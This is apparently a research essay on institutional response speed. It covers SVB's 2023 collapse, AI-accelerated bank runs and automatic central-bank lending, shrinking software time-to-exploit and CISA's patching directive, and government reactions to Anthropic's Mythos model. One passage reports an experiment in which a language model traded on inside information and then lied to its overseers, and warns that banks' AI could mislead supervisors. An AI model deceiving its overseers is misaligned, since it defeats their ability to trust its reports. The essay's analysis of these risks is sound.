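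The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that by the summer of 2022 SVB's revised stress test was showing a cash shortage, which reached about $18 billion over a 30-day horizon at the end of August. In its ratings letter that month, the Fed still called the bank's buffer sufficient. In October SVB's managers changed the test's assumptions, which cut the cash requirement by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to examine it in 2023. Early that year, reviewers objected that SVB had not justified its assumption that a large part of withdrawals would come only after day 30. They had not finished their review when the run began.

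Sixteen months passed between the six findings and the run. By then SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Unflinching’ Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank’s downfall*. In the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its own review, the reviewers called the Fed's supervision "too deliberative" and too focused on gathering more evidence. They also blamed a policy change that had increased the burden of proof on supervisors.

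Most of the 16 months was decision lag, but supervisors had not fully recognized the problem. They saw that SVB managed its liquidity badly but still believed it had enough.

On the Thursday of the run, SVB told supervisors in the morning that deposits were stable, and Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, learned only that evening that there was "essentially a bank run", according to Kitco's *TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors* (2023).

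SVB then faced delays in borrowing from the Fed's discount window, which lends to banks against collateral, because most of its bonds were held elsewhere. It tried to move $20 billion of assets that BNY Mellon held for it but missed BNY Mellon's daily cut-off, according to Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed*. BNY Mellon agreed to try anyway. The Fed then required a test transfer and did not extend its deadline of 4 p.m. Pacific time. The transfer went through on Friday, the day regulators closed the bank, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Six Colors' *When bank runs run faster than banks*.

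*Lender of Last Resort* (2025) argues that SVB was still solvent and that operational limits and regulatory decisions kept it from getting a large enough loan. But $20 billion was only a fifth of what customers were waiting to withdraw, and losses on SVB's bonds had almost used up its capital. The Federal Reserve reviewers thought better preparation might have slowed the failure but not necessarily prevented it.

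The authorities acted far more quickly once SVB had failed. On Sunday 12 March, the Treasury, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) promised that all depositors at SVB and at Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had just closed, could have their money on Monday. The Fed also opened an emergency programme that lent for up to a year against safe bonds, valuing them at face value instead of their lower market price. Officials had done something similar before. *SVB collapse puts Fed's faith in a strong, low-risk financial system* (Schneider, Reuters, 2023) described a playbook that the Fed had developed in 2008 and expanded during the pandemic.

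The weekend helped because depositors could not wire money out through Fedwire while officials negotiated. Fedwire, the system that carries most large payments between American banks, was closed from Friday evening until Sunday evening.

It is hard to say how much the rescue contributed to the recovery. Most of the runs that Cipriani and colleagues identified happened on Monday, after the announcement, and the outflows stopped on Tuesday. Almost all the affected banks borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-sponsored lenders, and only a few borrowed from the Fed. Three-quarters of the affected banks ended the week with more cash than before. According to the Richmond Fed, First Republic still failed on 1 May. The FDIC put the loss to its insurance fund from SVB alone at about $16.1 billion.

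Lasting changes came more slowly. In July 2023 American regulators issued guidance advising banks to prepare to use the discount window and to test their access regularly. The guidance addresses the collateral problem but isn't binding. In 2024 Barr said the Fed was considering requiring larger banks to keep cash and collateral ready to cover part of their uninsured deposits.

The main international standard, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics questioned whether this 30-day assumption would give enough protection once AI manages banks' cash.

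### From profit to survival

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada have developed the fullest argument that AI would speed up such crises. In their account, a bank tries to make as much profit as it can within its risk limits on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day, when a crisis threatens, it tries to survive.

Each bank then has to choose whether to run or stay. A bank that runs sells risky assets, calls in loans and withdraws funding from others, while one that stays keeps its positions or even buys what others are selling. If a crisis is coming, the first to run gets the best prices. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87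 billion.

AI can process the news, reach a decision and place orders much faster than a committee of bankers. This gives every bank a reason to use it and to fear that others will run first. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that crises that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, put part of this argument into a mathematical model. Investors who stay earn b − c if there is no crisis and lose c if there is one. Those who run earn nothing either way. The system's resilience, θ, is the share of investors who must get out to cause a crisis. A human who tries to run succeeds with probability p, while an AI agent always succeeds. If AI agents make up a share μ of investors, a run brings the system down whenever θ is below

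θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. With only human investors, the threshold is 0.3. It rises to 0.4 if half the investors are AI agents and to 0.5 if all of them are. A system that breaks when 35% of investors leave would survive with only human investors but fail in the other two cases, even though its finances are the same.

The effect depends heavily on p. If humans already succeed in withdrawing their money 95% of the time, replacing all of them with AI raises the threshold only from 0.475 to 0.5. At SVB, customers got about $42 billion of the $142 billion they requested, so many of them would have gained from acting sooner. But they could not all have gone first, so it is unrealistic to assume that every AI agent withdraws its money from a bank that is running out of cash.

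In the model, the better information that AI provides also makes behaviour more uniform, so that almost everyone stays or almost everyone runs. When many AI systems share information, they can act together more easily, which resembles the herding that regulators fear among trading agents.

However, the model has no measure of time and represents speed only as a better chance of getting out. The prediction of crises that unfold in minutes or hours is therefore Danielsson and Uthemann's judgment about how banks would use AI, not a result of the equations.

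*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) argues that a bank's AI will take the central bank's likely response into account. If the AI predicts that help will come too late, it may withdraw funds during a shock that it would otherwise have waited out. Slow institutions would then make crises more likely as well as harder to contain.

Supervisors might miss the danger because they track risk with indicators based on past behaviour, such as price volatility and how quickly depositors left in earlier crises. AI that buys during small dips would make these indicators look better. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to bring less day-to-day volatility but more extreme crises, so until the first large shock, a central bank could conclude that AI was stabilising markets. SVB's stress test had a similar weakness without any AI, because it assumed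 that many depositors would wait more than a month to withdraw.

### Would it really take minutes?

There is little public evidence that AI already makes these decisions. Danielsson wrote in August 2026 that the treasury function, which manages a bank's cash, was already one of the largest users of AI in banks, but gave no figures. The 2025 brief said that some banks were using AI extensively in treasury work but did not name them. This use could range from forecasting the next day's payments to selling bonds without human approval, and only the second would start a run.

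The 2023 runs also began with depositors, mostly companies. AI agents that manage company cash could therefore matter as much as those inside banks, and they could still matter if humans managed every bank's treasury.

If a treasurer needed ten minutes to approve each sale, a crisis could not unfold in seconds, but it could still unfold in an hour. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that a requirement for human approval would last, because banks that removed people from the process would have an advantage over competitors. They also doubt that people can properly oversee decisions made at machine speed.

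Payment systems set a firmer limit on speed. A bank can sell a government bond in a fraction of a second, but the cash normally arrives on the next business day. In Danielsson's timetable, AI agents react within seconds, banks withdraw liquidity over minutes to hours, and demands for extra collateral cause strain over hours to days. Prices could therefore collapse within minutes, but a bank would probably take longer to run out of cash.

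The limit on payment hours can change. FedNow, an instant payment service the Fed launched in July 2023, runs day and night but caps the size of each payment. If large payments also moved at all hours, officials would lose the weekend pause they had in 2023. Limited hours can also hinder a rescue, as they did when SVB missed the deadlines for moving collateral.

Faster decisions could also calm a run. In Danielsson and Uthemann's theory, when AI systems estimate that a shock is manageable, they can buy assets from panicking sellers within moments and stop prices from falling. AI might also help a threatened bank find collateral and arrange loans. The banks that survived in March 2023 did so largely by borrowing quickly, and SVB struggled partly because it had not prepared to.

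### Lending that starts automatically

Switching the AI off in a crisis may not be possible. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, points out that banks may depend on these systems to function, so a shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevents. Danielsson and Uthemann instead want central banks to be able to respond as fast as the AI does.

Their main proposal is lending that starts without a human decision. The central bank would choose market indicators and trigger levels in advance. When an indicator crossed its level, banks would gain access to cash or securities, and large nonbank firms might qualify too. Borrowers would arrange their collateral beforehand. The central bank would lend less than the collateral is worth, a reduction called a haircut, so $100 of bonds might secure a $90 loan.

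Such lending could prevent a run by making it unprofitable. Suppose running is profitable only if prices fall by 20%, and every bank's AI takes into account that the central bank will lend freely after a fall of 10%. If the lending stops the fall, banks no longer gain by running. Like a circuit breaker, this lending is decided on before the crisis, but it supplies money instead of stopping trade. It removes the decision lag but only part of the implementation lag. SVB, for example, could not have used such a loan unless its collateral had already been at the Fed.

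The usual objection to automatic central bank lending is moral hazard. A bank that can count on a loan has less reason to hold cash or to avoid depositors who may all leave together. Haircuts on collateral protect the central bank from losses, but they only partly restore the bank's reason to be careful. It is also hard to design an automatic trigger that distinguishes a sound bank that is short of cash from an insolvent one. Even people who had days to consider the question disagreed about which SVB was.

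Banks might also game the system. The Fed's 2023 emergency programme had public, fixed terms, although it was not automatic. By the end of that year, banks could borrow from it at a lower rate than the Fed paid on their reserves and keep the difference. The Fed closed this gap in January 2024. At the end of February, almost a year after the runs, the programme still had $164 billion in outstanding loans, compared with $2.2 billion at the discount window, according to Bank Director (2024).

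Danielsson and Uthemann's own work strengthens this objection. Danielsson calls the rulebook for individual banks an unusually good target for AI because it is public and changes little. Published triggers would have the same weakness. An AI system might sell just enough to push an indicator past the trigger, or take more risk because it can predict where the losses will stop. Central banks could keep the triggers secret, but then banks' AI couldn't rely on the lending, so the lending would do less to discourage a run.

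### Asking banks' AI what it would do

The other proposal is to connect the authorities' AI directly to the AI that banks use. A central bank could use its system to query each bank's system about how it would respond to a shock, such as a sudden fall in bond prices. The central bank's system would add up the responses, work out the effect on the market, and repeat the query with the new prices. After several rounds, the results might show that a modest shock makes every bank sell, or that a certain kind of loan stops the selling. The banks would not have to hand over their underlying data.

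The Bank of England ran a similar exercise with people in 2024, when it asked financial firms how they would act in an imagined market crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI could do this much faster, over more rounds and with less work for the firms. In a real crisis, the central bank's AI could use the links to test possible responses and choose one, either by itself or with a person watching.

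All of this depends on honest and accurate answers. SVB's managers made a cash shortage look smaller by changing the assumptions in a stress test, and a bank could similarly train or instruct its AI to give reassuring replies. The AI might also mislead without being told to. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues told a language model to make profits and obey securities law. The model traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers.

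Supervisors could compare the answers with what banks do during small shocks. That would catch some false replies, but a system that behaves as predicted on ordinary days may still act differently in a crisis unlike any in its training data. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves argue that AI is least reliable in such crises. Repeated questioning could also lead banks' systems to learn to run together, if they can infer from each new round how their competitors answered.

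## How quickly software flaws are exploited and patched

Unlike the crash of 2010 and the bank runs of 2023, which were single events, attacks on software never stop. It is therefore useful to compare how soon, on average, attackers start using a flaw with how soon the people who run the software fix it. Security companies have published figures on both since well before capable AI agents existed.

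### From flaw to patch

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the maker didn't intend, such as read private files or take control of the machine. It may go unnoticed for years. A researcher who finds one normally tells the maker privately. The maker then writes a patch, a change to the program that fixes the mistake, and publishes it with a notice describing the flaw. Every organisation that uses the program has to install the patch on each of its machines, often after checking that it doesn't break anything else.

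Publishing a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to locate it. They then race to exploit it before users install the patch. Specialists call a flaw that attackers first exploit after disclosure an "n-day", because n days have passed since disclosure. A flaw that attackers find first is called a "zero-day", because the maker has had no warning and users have no patch to install.

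Time-to-exploit is the number of days between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. It is negative if the attack came first.

### From 63 days to minus seven

Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates computer break-ins, has figures going back to 2018 on how quickly attackers exploit software flaws. The first three averages below come from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*, the fourth from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two from the same site's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

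| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018 to 2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021 to 2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

These figures are means, so a few extreme cases can change them a lot. Mandiant excluded 15 outliers from the 2023 calculation. Including them would have raised the average from five days to 47, so the size of that year's drop depends heavily on the decision to exclude them.

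The mean also combines zero-days, which lower it, with n-days, which raise it, so it falls when zero-days become more common, even if attackers work no faster. Between 2020 and 2022 the share of zero-days hardly changed (61%, then 62%), so Mandiant's researchers interpreted the fall in the mean from 44 days to 32 as a real increase in speed. In 2023 the share of zero-days rose to 70%.

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers exploit zero-days an average of 10 days before the patch and n-days an average of 100 days after it. If 62% of the exploited flaws are zero-days, the mean time from patch to exploitation is 0.38 × 100 − 0.62 × 10, or about 32 days. If 70% are zero-days, it is 23 days. In this example, the larger share of zero-days accounts for about a third of the drop from 32 days to five.

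Attackers also got faster at exploiting n-days. In 2023 they exploited 12% of them within a day of disclosure and 56% within a month, according to *Mandiant*, a CPO Magazine article on that year's data. Only two n-days went more than six months before the first attack, whereas in earlier years at least a quarter had. But Mandiant published these figures in October 2024, so they leave out flaws disclosed in 2023 and first attacked after that date, which would raise the average time to exploitation. Many of the dates are also estimates, because victims often disclose only the month or quarter of an attack. And companies have become better at detecting zero-days, which may explain some of the apparent increase.

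The security firm Flashpoint also tracks the time to exploitation, based partly on an American government list of exploited flaws. According to TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*, Flashpoint's average fell from 745 days in 2018 to 44 in 2025, and more than 80% of the exploited flaws it tracked over four years were n-days, whereas Mandiant found mostly zero-days. The two firms' figures for 2025 differ by 51 days, but both series fall steeply, so the decline is much better established than the actual number of days.

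### More repairs, and a longer queue

Flashpoint used a list kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American civilian government networks. The list covers flaws that attackers are known to have used, so organisations have most reason to fix these. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, according to CISA officials quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CPO Magazine puts the previous median at 32 days. Since most of these flaws were not fully fixed, the median presumably covers only those that were, which would mean the typical flaw stayed open for longer.

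Defenders did more repair work in 2025 than in 2024 but still fell behind, because the load grew faster. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys contributed to Verizon's study. Qualys counted 296 million instances of catalogued flaws in 2024 and 527 million in 2025, an increase of 78%, where an instance is one flaw on one machine. Defenders closed roughly 216 million instances within four weeks in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, an increase of almost 60%. The share still open after four weeks therefore rose from 27% to 35%.

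The median time from detecting an instance of a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days. This is compatible with Verizon's 43 days, which is the time until a flaw is fully fixed. An organisation with the same flaw on a thousand machines may patch most of them in the first week and need another month for the last few.

Abbasi concludes that any process that depends on human review and approval has reached its limit, and that only automated patching can close the gap. Qualys sells software for this, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Some of the growth in instances may also come from customers connecting more machines. Still, organisations knew about these flaws and in most cases had a patch, so the delay was in implementation.

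### What a patch can't do

Imagine an organisation that installs every patch after 43 days. With an average time-to-exploit of 63 days, it would finish 20 days before the first attack. At minus seven days, it is exposed for 50 days. If it cuts its own delay to three days, the exposure shrinks to 10, and if it installs each patch the moment it appears, seven days remain. Those seven days are beyond the reach of any patching team. (The averages come from different samples, so this illustrates the logic and does not estimate anyone's real exposure.)

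Patching still protects organisations that the first attackers did not reach. Help Net Security reported that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches came out in July 2025, and that three more began exploiting it afterwards. An organisation that patched on the first day was safe from those three, provided nobody had already broken in.

That condition matters because patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it to get in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that attackers using BRICKSTORM, a hidden access tool, stayed inside for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so they can no longer tell how such an intruder got in.

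An organisation's best protection against a zero-day is to limit how far an intruder can go. It can divide its network into sections, so that someone who breaks into a web server can't reach the payroll system, and it can restrict which accounts may change important machines. After that, the damage depends on how quickly it can restore what it lost. Ransomware criminals understand this and now look for the backups first. In one case Mandiant investigated, attackers wiped millions of backup files from cloud storage. Mandiant therefore advises organisations to keep a separate recovery environment, with copies that nobody can alter from the main network.

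### A three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered American civilian agencies to change how they decide what to patch first. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04 sets deadlines according to four criteria:

- whether outsiders can reach the machine over the internet
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws
- whether an attacker can automate the whole attack
- whether a successful attack gives total control or only partial control

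Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every flaw, catalogued or not, but agencies must answer the first themselves. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the sixteen possible combinations of answers, which reduce to a few rules.

| Criteria met | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
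| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| One | 14 days if the flaw is in the catalogue, 60 if the machine is exposed or the attack can be automated, next major upgrade if the only criterion is total control |
| None | Next major upgrade |

The three-day deadline applies to flaws that meet at least three of the four criteria, though news reports mostly described it as requiring all four. If a flaw with this deadline is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also investigate whether anyone has already broken in. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA advises agencies to decide within two hours of the flaw's listing whether they are affected, save evidence from the machines' memory before patching, start containment within a day, and produce a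 report within 72 hours.

The directive replaced two older ones. One, from 2019, covered systems that outsiders could reach over the internet. The other, from 2021, created the catalogue and gave agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws and six months to fix older ones, whichever machine was affected. The new rules are stricter for a few flaws and more relaxed for many others. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of instances fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems*. The change is a sensible response to the overload in the Qualys data, since it frees staff for the most important repairs.

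It is less certain whether agencies can meet the deadline. Chris Butera of CISA said the agency chose three days over 24 hours because three was fast but achievable. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can keep to them, CyberScoop reported. For an agency with a million open instances, even 1% means 10,000 urgent repairs. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The guidance also does not cover flaws that have no patch or attacks that begin before CISA lists the flaw, the firm noted, and these cases are behind Mandiant's negative average.

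The directive also shows how quickly an institution adapts. By October 2024, when Mandiant published the five-day average for 2023, a two-week deadline was already too slow for many flaws. CISA replaced it 20 months later and gave agencies another 180 days to meet the new deadlines in full. That period ends on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the American government, requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date. If models' cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, it would grow to about 2.4 times its starting length in those 180 days.

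### How much of the speed is due to AI?

CISA (2026) gave AI as one reason for the new directive, because it may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attack, and linked the directive to an executive order on AI from the week before. The forecast is reasonable, but most of the decline in Mandiant's time-to-exploit series came too early for AI to explain it. Of the 70-day fall between 2018–19 and 2025, 58 days had occurred by 2023, before capable AI agents existed, and 64 by 2024.

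The patching figures are also too early to reflect the AI models of 2026, because Verizon's data cover November 2024 to October 2025. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures. Rapid7, another security firm, likewise found that attackers relied on proven methods that year.

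Closer cooperation between criminals, rather than automation, explains one large speed-up in Mandiant's report. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group, which steals data or demands a ransom. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell more than a thousandfold, from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The groups now work together directly, and the first often installs the second's tools during the original break-in, so it no longer has to advertise the access and find a buyer.

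In 2025, to avoid detection, a few malicious programs queried language models while running, and criminals used AI to write more personal messages to their victims. Investigators can rarely tell whether an attacker used a model to write code, so the true share of attacks involving AI may be larger than their reports suggest. But it would have to be much larger to account for a decline that began in 2018.

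### The attacks of autumn 2026

The evidence for AI's influence becomes stronger in autumn 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that at the start of September, companies such as Microsoft were releasing noticeably more patches, but nobody had yet observed widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws.

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to better ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the centre did not find them new in kind. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

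Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but reports are an imperfect count of attacks because one break-in at a company that stores data for others can produce many reports. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

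These figures are the best sign so far that AI has sped up attacks, because the rise was sudden, appeared in more than one country and has a plausible mechanism. However, none of them isolates AI's effect as a controlled comparison would. An attack that costs almost nothing is worth trying on targets that a human attacker would have ignored. An AI agent can also keep trying after repeated failures, when a human might lose interest.

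The British centre's judgment about good practice can support either side of the argument about whether institutions can adapt. It means known defences still work against AI-assisted attackers, so organisations can act without waiting for new ones. But organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the catalogued flaws in 2025, before this rise began. Even if good practice stops nearly every attack, cheaper attacks will do a lot of damage with old methods if few organisations follow it consistently.

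The public warnings came about two months after the increase. That is a short time to recognize a problem by the standards of financial regulation, but long compared with a three-day patching deadline. The agencies may have warned some targets privately before then.

### AI on the defenders' side

AI can also find flaws before attackers do. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Patches took 45 minutes on average. Open-source software is an easier setting than a company's ageing and poorly documented systems, but models have improved a great deal since then. CISA officials wrote in June 2026 that AI had vastly increased the pace at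 which both researchers and attackers discover flaws.

Software makers can therefore use AI to patch flaws faster, but organisations still took a median of 43 days to install patches in Verizon's data. Each flaw fixed with AI's help adds a patch to a backlog that was already growing, and attackers can use that patch to locate the flaw on machines that haven't installed it. Britain's cyber centre had warned of the risks for organisations that can't keep up with the faster pace, so better flaw discovery could leave slow organisations more exposed for a while, even as fast ones become safer.

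Abbasi recommends installing updates automatically, which would help with the backlog. But a mistake in an update would then reach every machine as quickly as the update itself.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers. The update supplied 21 pieces of information to a program that expected 20, which crashed the program and the whole computer. No attack or AI was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, or less than 1% of all Windows computers.

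The machines could not start, so most could not download a correction. Staff had to repair many by hand, one at a time, and it took about ten days to get 99% of CrowdStrike customers' Windows machines working again. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and some banks' customers could not reach their accounts, but the stock exchanges in New York and London kept trading.

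The CrowdStrike outage showed how a flaw or an attack at one supplier can become a systemic risk. Thousands of organisations that had no dealings with one another failed in the same hour because they had bought the same security product, which needed deep access to their computers and very quick updates to work. Sending the update to a small group of machines first would have caught the mistake, and CrowdStrike introduced staged releases afterwards. But staging delays patches, so a supplier has to weigh the danger of a bad update against the danger of leaving customers open to attack for a few more hours, a danger that grows as time-to-exploit falls.

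International financial regulators have also raised this concern about shared suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) monitors risks to the global financial system for the G20 countries. In a letter to finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August 2026, its chair, Andrew Bailey, called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" facing that system. According to FSB (2026), frontier models may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, which could undermine confidence across whole markets. Bailey emphasised how few companies provide the services on which finance depends, and asked firms to prepare for several of them, or a supplier they share, failing at the same time.

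Martin compares the letter with a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on a financial institution's hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might start a bank run. The register describes what the government should prepare for and does not predict that it will happen. AI could make such an attack cheaper to attempt, but the CrowdStrike outage suggests that the damage would depend more on how many firms shared the same system and how soon they could restore it.

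### Rebuilding from bare metal

The FSB's letter asked for the ability to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning on machines with no software on them. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England had also proposed recovery measures in the June speech on AI agents, including rebuilding from bare metal and arrangements for one bank to take over another's basic functions.

A bank that restarts an infected system may also restart the intruder's malware. It can avoid this by rebuilding from scratch, provided it has clean copies of everything it needs. The bank first has to restore the system that controls who can log in, because without it nobody can safely operate the rest. It then restores the programs that run accounts and payments, and finally the customers' data. If the last clean copy dates from midnight, staff have to reconstruct payments made since then from the records of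 other banks and payment systems. If the intruder had been inside for a year, like some of those in Mandiant's cases, finding a clean copy may be the hardest part.

Doing this in a few days would be impressive engineering but might still be too slow. Depositors withdrew a quarter of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits in one day, even though they could see their balances. A bank that can't show customers their balances may not have a week to recover. A takeover is meant to let another bank give customers access to their money and make their most urgent payments in the meantime.

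This only works if the second bank has a recent, readable record of what the first one owes to whom. Sheltered Harbor, a non-profit scheme founded in 2015, is a partial model for this in the United States. Participating banks save a copy of their customers' account data every night, in a common format, in a vault cut off from their own networks. Even with these copies, authorities would need to agree in advance on who bears the loss if some balances are wrong, and on whether a bank could serve several million extra customers at a day's notice.

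A takeover by another bank works best when the failure is confined to one bank. If the cause is a cloud provider or security product that both banks use, the rescuing bank may be offline too. Supervisors would have to pair banks that depend on different suppliers, which is difficult because, according to the FSB, there are so few suppliers.

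## How governments reacted to Claude Mythos and Fable 5 in 2026

In spring 2026, governments had to react to a new AI model before any known attack had used it. AI was clearly the source of this danger, unlike in the 2010 crash or the 2023 bank runs, so the dates of their reactions show how quickly governments can respond to AI progress itself.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Through a programme also called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than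 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had similar tools.

| Date | Step | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, and the US Treasury and Federal Reserve brief bank chiefs | 0 |
| 15 May | British authorities publish a joint statement | 38 |
| 2 June | President Trump signs executive order 14409 | 56 |
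| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 63 |
| 12 June | US Commerce Department restricts both models | 66 |
| 30 June | Commerce Department withdraws the restrictions | 84 |
| 1 August | Voluntary review framework due under the order | 116 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | 175 |
| 31 December | Companies' deadline for hiring auditors | 268 |
| 31 January 2027 | Companies' deadline for minimum internal standards | 299 |

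### A briefing without a record

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to an urgent, closed meeting. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were defending their systems, according to news reports cited in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The chiefs of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. JPMorgan's chief could not attend, but the bank already had the model.

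The Treasury and the Fed published nothing about the meeting and kept no written record of it, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment. Shah argues that this informality leaves the banks in a difficult legal position because nobody could establish what the officials had told them to do. If criminals broke into one of the five banks a year later, shareholders could sue its directors for ignoring a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials, and regulators could ask why the bank hadn't disclosed the risk or improved its security.

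Shah wants the agencies to decide in advance what would justify such a meeting and who must attend. Afterwards they would send each bank a confidential summary, and its board would have to document its response. Shah acknowledges that officials may be less frank if a court could later obtain the summary, and no court has yet ruled on a case like this. But writing the summary after the meeting would not delay the warning. Officials spoke to only five people, and a summary would give supervisors something to use with the thousands of banks that were not in the room.

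Britain issued its warning publicly, after 38 days. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury stated that frontier models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. Under the FCA text, financial firms should fix more flaws, faster, with automation where appropriate, and be ready for flaws in software they buy from others. The text describes none of this as a new expectation, but Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a clear signal of how the FCA will apply its existing rules. Those rules already required firms to withstand disruption, so the authorities could respond without drafting anything binding, but they also set no new deadline for firms that had neglected the rules.

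### How governments found out

The American recognition lag, measured from Anthropic's announcement, was zero because Anthropic had told officials about the model beforehand. Some officials also had information through government agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test major new models before and after release. But these agreements did not cover every leading developer, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Google, Microsoft and xAI did not agree to share early versions of their models until May, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). That was eight weeks after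 the bank briefing in Washington.

Anthropic could have released the model without a warning, as companies do with most software. Attackers and defenders would then have gained access at the same time, and governments might have learned of the danger from the first break-ins. Anthropic could also have used the model internally and told nobody, but then officials might not have heard of such abilities until a less cautious company developed a model with them.

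A developer also has to know what its own model can do. Sullivan & Cromwell's memo notes that Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this and discovered the ability through testing. Another company trying to make a better programming assistant could build a similar model and not learn of the ability until customers found it.

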